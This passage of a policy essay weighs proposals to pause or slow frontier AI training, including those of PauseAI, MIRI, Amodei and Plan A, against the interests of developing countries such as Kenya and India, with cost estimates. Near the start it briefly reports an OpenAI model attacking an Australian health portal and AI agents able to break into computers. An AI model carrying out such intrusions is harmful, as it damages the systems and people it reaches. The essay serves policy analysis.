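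The complaint about exclusion applies to the AI race as much as to a pause. The Congolese government had no say in whether OpenAI should build agents that can break into other people's computers. A pause that gave more countries a say would answer the complaint better than the present situation does, but giving every country a vote could take years to arrange. When asked in July how the UN could give the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table", Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, conceded that agreement among 193 members was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

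Smaller groups form faster but leave people out. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch ITU's AI for Good commission days after the Geneva dialogue opened. The commission has more than 40 members, including executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but none from civil society.

A pause conflicts with a country's sovereignty only if that country's own models come near the threshold where the pause applies. A high threshold would satisfy India for now, although that could change if Indian companies catch up. Any threshold low enough to have an effect would stop China's best developers.

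The view that frontier AI development is other countries' concern leads to indifference more than opposition. An Indian official who holds it has no reason to block or promote an agreement between the United States and China. Evidence that the danger crosses borders, such as the attack by an OpenAI model on an Australian health portal, might change the official's mind, but a better-designed pause would not provide that evidence.

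### Why statements are a poor guide to interests

Most of these positions required no sacrifice from the people who took them. Ruto did not have to give up a Kenyan model to sign the Call for Control, and Indian officials lost no influence over OpenAI when they declined to pause Indian research. A government may also be trying to promote its own industry. India's IT ministry, for example, is responsible for helping Indian technology companies grow, and officials in the health or labour ministry might weigh a pause differently.

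The people who would gain or lose most from a pause are largely absent from the record. No delegation speaks for parents whose child might die of malaria in 2034 for lack of a vaccine, or for street traders whom lenders' software would overlook. The least developed countries as a group have hardly addressed a pause, perhaps because they oppose it, don't care about it, or have too few diplomats to cover the subject.

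Governments were also responding to a specific proposal. In September that was Amodei's, which included restrictions on China but no promises to poor countries. Nobody has yet asked Kenya, Bangladesh or Bolivia about a pause that has an end date, exempts small models and compensates countries for the benefits it delays.

Governments would show their commitment more clearly by giving something up. If a new model failed an independent evaluation and Ruto's government refused to buy it, even though Kenyan hospitals wanted it and neighbouring countries went ahead, his signature would mean much more than it does now.

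## How pause proposals could protect development

Pause proposals cover chips, thresholds and inspections at length but contain very little about poor countries. Developing countries would have to negotiate for most of the protections they need, and each protection would require someone to give up money, safety or control.

### What the main proposals contain

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants every UN member to sign a treaty against training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, unless developers can guarantee that the systems are safe. The ban would not cover narrow AI, such as a program that finds cancer in scans. But an international agency would have to approve other training runs above a certain size, and PauseAI gives the example of a billion parameters. Some models that fit on a phone have almost four times as many, so a developer in Kampala might need approval to train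 the kind of small AI that the World Bank recommends. PauseAI now describes its aim more simply, as a temporary pause on training the most powerful general systems.

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. People could keep using the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, but nobody could train another model on that scale, because each took four to five times as much computing as the treaty would allow.

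Developers would be allowed to use up to 10^23 operations to adapt an existing model, far more than they would need to add a local language. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of Hausa therefore takes about 5 × 10^19 operations, half a percent of the level at which monitoring would start.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would use the time to set up stable international oversight, and scientists would then work on powerful AI that people can control.

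The plans of 2026 aim more to slow AI development than to stop it. Amodei wants companies to limit the rate of unchecked progress. According to Fudan University, Anthropic expects a pause by one laboratory to achieve much less than a joint pause in which laboratories in several countries can verify that the others have stopped. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies in several countries would keep advancing slowly under this plan. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Plan A also aims to spread AI broadly.

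The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

| Proposal | What it halts or slows | Existing and specialised AI | Who decides | When it ends | Offer to developing countries |
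|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training beyond GPT-4's level | Narrow AI exempt; an agency approves deployment of general models | A new agency under a UN-wide treaty | When developers can guarantee safety, possibly never | None specific |
| MIRI | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Free to use; medical and industrial AI may continue | The United States and China | When the danger has passed, possibly after decades | Security and access to AI infrastructure for those who join |
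| *A Narrow Path* | The most powerful models | Not the target | New international institutions | After 20 years | None specific in its summary |
| Amodei's pacing plan | The rate of progress at the frontier | Free to use | Companies and democratic governments, later others | No date | None specific |
| Plan A | The rate of progress, with a halt of about two years | Spreads widely | Mainly the United States and China | Superintelligence in 2040 | Broad spread of AI |
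| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models and, if the government chooses, the rate of progress | Free unless the regulator blocks a model | A US regulator | No date reported | None reported |

### Who is entitled to benefit

In the 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, developed forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for generations, while mothers and babies elsewhere died. Volvo, by contrast, let every carmaker use its 1959 seat belt free of charge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, start from these two cases and argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They give five reasons:

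- People have human rights to things such as health and education, which technology can help to provide.
- Those who can do a great deal of good by sharing a technology have reason to do so.
- Nobody chooses the country they are born in.
- Inventors build on knowledge that people all over the world have accumulated.
- Unfair global economic rules helped to create today's inequality.

None of these reasons is decisive on its own. The human rights argument, for instance, applies only until people's basic needs are met, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that many rights depend on AI yet.

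Their claim applies most directly to existing models. Cutting off a Nairobi clinic from GPT-4o would resemble hiding the forceps. Declining to train a dangerous model is different because there is nothing to share yet, and because the claim covers only technologies that people can expect to do enormous good. Someone who expects the next model to cure malaria will reply that the claim covers it. The two sides then disagree about how likely a cure and a catastrophe are, rather than about who deserves to benefit.

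Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, propose a more practical standard with four tests for AI arrangements: who gets the benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether poorer countries build their own capacity. They regard sharing as a legal duty of cooperation under the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. China has ratified that covenant, but the United States, which has the most frontier AI companies, has not, so the legal argument is weakest against it.

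Effoduh and colleagues did not write about pauses, but their tests show what the drafts lack. MIRI's draft does reasonably well on administrative costs, because the United States and China would pay the regular budget. MIRI acknowledges that the world would forgo useful AI abilities, but its draft does not compensate the countries that lose out. It does worst on voice. Plan A comes closest to passing the test of benefits, but spreading AI broadly will not train engineers in countries such as Malawi unless someone funds the training.

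### Exemptions for small AI and medical research

A treaty can exempt small AI by setting its threshold high enough, and medical AI by permitting specific kinds of work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation among the uses that may continue. The leading countries give up almost nothing by allowing these exemptions, which also make a halt easier to defend to voters who are waiting for new treatments.

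One objection to exemptions is that they become loopholes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run just under the ceiling could produce a model that would take 27 times as much computing to train today. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which would hold back the people who make models for phones.

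Negotiators could protect some of that work by exempting methods that only shrink a finished model or use it to train a smaller one. These methods make existing abilities cheaper to use without adding to what the best model can do. They would still help criminals run many copies of a model, so the exemption is safer for a language tutor than for a model that can break into computers.

Medical research is hard to exempt from a pause because a general model that can plan experiments on malaria may also be able to plan experiments on AI, and a specialised biology model might help somebody design a dangerous virus. A company could also call its next general model a medical one to get the exemption. MIRI's draft would let a technical body authorise and monitor individual medical training runs. Inspectors could make the loophole much smaller by testing what a model can do instead of relying on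 its label, but a small laboratory in Cape Town may then wait months for an inspector.

### Guaranteed access to existing models

Companies could promise to keep a model available for ten years at no more than today's price, and their governments could promise not to cut off users abroad. This would be cheap. At the four cents per patient that Penda's model cost in Kenya, providing advice for one visit a year to each of the roughly 1.2 billion people in the least developed countries would cost about $48 million a year. Companies would have a reason to agree, because they would have only existing models to sell during a halt.

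But a promise of access is easy to break. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, its cyber-defence programme, to European organisations for the first time, including the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Access is Not Safety* (Wan, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) reports that Europe lost this access the same month. If the US government can shut out Europe's cybersecurity agency within weeks, Malawi's health ministry should not rely on a letter of assurance.

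Two additions would strengthen the guarantee. A treaty could require any withdrawal to apply in every country at once, so that American hospitals would object along with African ones. Companies could also deposit copies of older models with trusted hosts in several regions, though they would lose some control because thieves would have more places to steal from.

### Shared computing power

UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* puts cloud computing penetration at 15% in Africa and 71% in Europe. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* describes a discussion about a global alliance that would share computing power, with lessons from Gavi, which pools donor money to buy vaccines for poor countries.

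Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, which are commonly used for AI, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a thousand would cost about $31 million, excluding electricity, cooling and staff. Running all year, they would supply 8.8 million chip-hours, nearly as many as the Indian government had allocated to its national programme by July 2026.

A halt to training would also leave chips idle at the leading companies, which could lend out computing time on them. Inspectors would already be watching these chips, so lending them would add little danger. However, the companies might prefer to rent them to paying customers, and would want them back when the halt ended. A university would then lose any research programme that depended on the borrowed computing time.

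Some pause proposals would make local computing harder. MIRI's draft would require any cluster larger than 16 H100s to move to a monitored facility, and would keep the number of facilities small enough for inspectors to cover. Governments would probably keep the large sites in America and China and close small ones in Africa. Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not buy AI chips. Participants in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* argued that sovereignty depends less on owning machines than on having real influence over how AI develops, but those who use someone else's servers have that influence only if their contract provides it.

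### A fund, and who would pay into it

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, António Guterres called for a global fund of $3 billion to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The sum was a target for voluntary contributions. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will have to raise whatever is missing.

Three billion dollars is 44 cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries, or about $2.50 for each person in the least developed countries. It would pay for 73 million people to get one year of data at a reduced price, using the $41 reduction calculated earlier for someone who earns $1,000.

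*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to speed up international access to AI's benefits. It mentions a global fund, larger aid budgets, companies giving away profits above a set level, and an "AI Growth Bond", which would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives the Windfall Clause, a company's promise to give away such profits, as an example of deliberate redistribution.

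Sharing AI companies' profits with poor countries would work better during a boom than during a pause. If a pause lowered profits and share prices, the money would shrink just when those countries needed compensation. Fixed contributions would be more reliable, and governments could also pay in before the pause starts.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the US government could use money or monitored access to advanced models to persuade other states to join a coalition on safe AI. That gives the US a reason to pay the United Arab Emirates but not Niger, so money for the poorest countries would need a separate commitment.

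### Taxes on AI use

A tax could provide money every year without new pledges. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax", a surcharge on what an AI company bills for running a model. It would apply only to use by final consumers, and the cloud company that runs the model would check the amounts. The country where people use the AI would collect the money, even if the servers are abroad.

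A 10% tax on AI use, collected by the country where the users live, would give poorer countries some revenue from foreign companies, but not much. If a million people in a poor country each used $5 worth of AI a year, its government would collect $500,000. A rich country with 100 million users who each spent $200 a year would collect $2 billion. To help poor countries much, the rich country would have to share some of that revenue with them. A twentieth of it would be $100 million a year.

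Free chatbots have no bill to tax, and neither do open models that people run on their own machines, which Irwin and colleagues call an unsolved problem. A uniform tax per token would also charge people more for using languages that models split into many tokens, such as Kinyarwanda, so Irwin and colleagues want different rates. They acknowledge that the leading AI countries could veto the tax. One advantage of the tax over profit sharing is that it would keep raising revenue during a pause in training, because people would go on using existing models.

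### Votes in the body that starts and ends a pause

Under MIRI's draft, an Executive Council of the United States and China would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The two could invite other countries to join the debate, or add powerful ones to the council later. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because a small council can act quickly and because the agreement wouldn't work without these two countries. Both points are true, but neither justifies letting the United States and China also decide which medical projects in Kenya get an exemption.

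*New AI safety treaty paper out* would leave the threshold to national AI safety institutes, which most poor countries don't have. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) instead suggests that the UN combine a common system for evaluating frontier models with a framework for access and capacity. Danish's *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (South Centre, 2026) warns that talks scattered over many forums have often pushed developing countries' priorities aside. Putting safety and access on the same agenda would help prevent this.

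Splitting decisions between two bodies would allow a quick response while giving poorer countries a say. A small council could order an emergency halt. A larger board with equal numbers of richer and poorer countries, as in the ozone fund, would decide on exemptions, spending and any extension beyond two years. The countries leading in AI may refuse this arrangement because they would lose some control, although more countries would help enforce the halt. The board might also end a halt too early if enough members put growth first or trade their votes on an extension for more aid.

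### Fixed end dates

What happens when negotiators disagree matters as much as the end date. Under MIRI's draft, a proposed change fails unless the council agrees, so a dispute between America and China would leave the halt in place. A review conference would meet every three years, and a country could leave after 12 months' notice, but the halt would not expire. With a fixed end date, the halt would lapse unless members renewed it, so those who wanted more time would have to make the case for extending it.

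A fixed end date is very easy for governments to set, and it makes joining less risky for a country that fears being stuck in an indefinite pause. But companies could stockpile chips and ideas for that date, and safety research may not be finished by then. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might substantially reduce the danger but still be too short.

People who favour a long halt disagree about how it should end. In an online discussion, *New report*, one participant rejected the complaint that MIRI's treaty lacks an exit plan, because the governing body can change the rules. But only two countries sit on that council, so every other country would have to wait for those two to agree. A gradual ending would partly solve this. For example, the ceiling could triple each year after the second unless majorities of both richer and poorer countries voted to hold it.

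### Does wider access spread danger?

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) lists three pillars of benefit sharing: redistribution, the transfer of technology and skills, and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. These can conflict, because an AI agent that helps a Bangladeshi bank find weaknesses in its computers could also help thieves find them.

The danger depends on what people share. Sharing money or finished medicines spreads no AI capability. Giving people access to a model on a company's server spreads some, but the company can watch for misuse and block accounts. No one can take back a model once others have downloaded it, or an engineer's knowledge of how to train a better one.

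A clinic's access to an AI model is most secure when the clinic has a copy on its own computer, but the world is safest from misuse when the company keeps the only copy and can cut off access. Clinics and schools should usually have their own copies of models that read eye scans or explain fractions, since these have little potential for misuse. Models that can carry out cyberattacks should stay on monitored servers, with some access reserved for banks and hospitals in poor countries that need them for defence.

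### One package, two countries

Suppose governments agreed on these terms, which combine several of the options:

- From January 2027, nobody trains a model with more than 10^25 operations for two years. PauseAI and Anthropic's June proposal both use this figure.
- Existing models stay available for ten years at no more than today's prices.
- The least developed countries share a $3 billion fund for electricity, connections and skills.
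- The halt expires unless majorities of both richer and poorer countries extend it.

A least developed country with 20 million people who each produce $600 a year has an annual output of $12 billion. The IMF estimates that AI could raise output by 4% over ten years in a well-prepared Sub-Saharan Africa. If this country could gain as much, and between a tenth and a half of the gain depended on new models, a two-year halt would cost it $91 million to $456 million over the decade. With the 0.2% gain that the IMF expects at today's preparedness, the halt would cost $5 million to $23 million.

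The country's share of the fund would be $50 million, which exceeds the loss at today's preparedness but not the loss for a country that is ready for AI. Spending it well could change the result, because being prepared a year earlier is worth about $456 million over the decade. Preparing ten weeks earlier would offset the smaller loss, and preparing a year earlier would offset the larger. The share comes to $2.50 a person, which could conceivably bring preparation forward by ten weeks but not by a year.

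India would get nothing from this fund. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for developing economies, AI raises growth by 0.8 percentage points a year. If India gains that much and the same shares of the gain depend on new models, a two-year delay would leave its output 0.16% to 0.8% lower, or $6 billion to $32 billion a year in an economy of about $4 trillion. If Amodei is right that India could grow by 20 to 25% a year, the delay would leave its output more than a fifth lower while the fast growth lasted.

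| | Least developed country | India |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost | $5–23 million over ten years at today's preparedness; $91–456 million if well prepared | $6–32 billion a year; far more if Amodei is right |
| Money received | $50 million | None |
| Existing models | Secure for ten years | Secure for ten years |
| Its own training | No large runs to stop | Continues below the ceiling |
| Influence on an extension | One vote | One vote, and the option of hosting laboratories if it stays out |
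| What nobody replaces | Lives lost while a treatment is delayed | The same, and possibly years of very fast growth |

Both countries would also benefit if the pause reduced the danger. If it lowered the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save on average 2,000 lives in the smaller country and about 145,000 in India.

India would care most about the ceiling on training compute. A limit of 10^25 operations per model would hardly restrict its national programme, but MIRI's limit of 10^24 would. Sarvam plans a model with 105 billion parameters. If it used all of them for every token, it could train on only about 1.6 trillion tokens before reaching MIRI's limit, far fewer than developers now commonly use. If it used a tenth of them at a time, it could train on ten times as many tokens. Indian negotiators would therefore have good reason to give up money in exchange for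 a higher ceiling.

The smaller country has no such trade to make. Its negotiators should ask for the $50 million before the halt begins, because once the large countries sign, nobody will need its vote until the extension comes up two years later.
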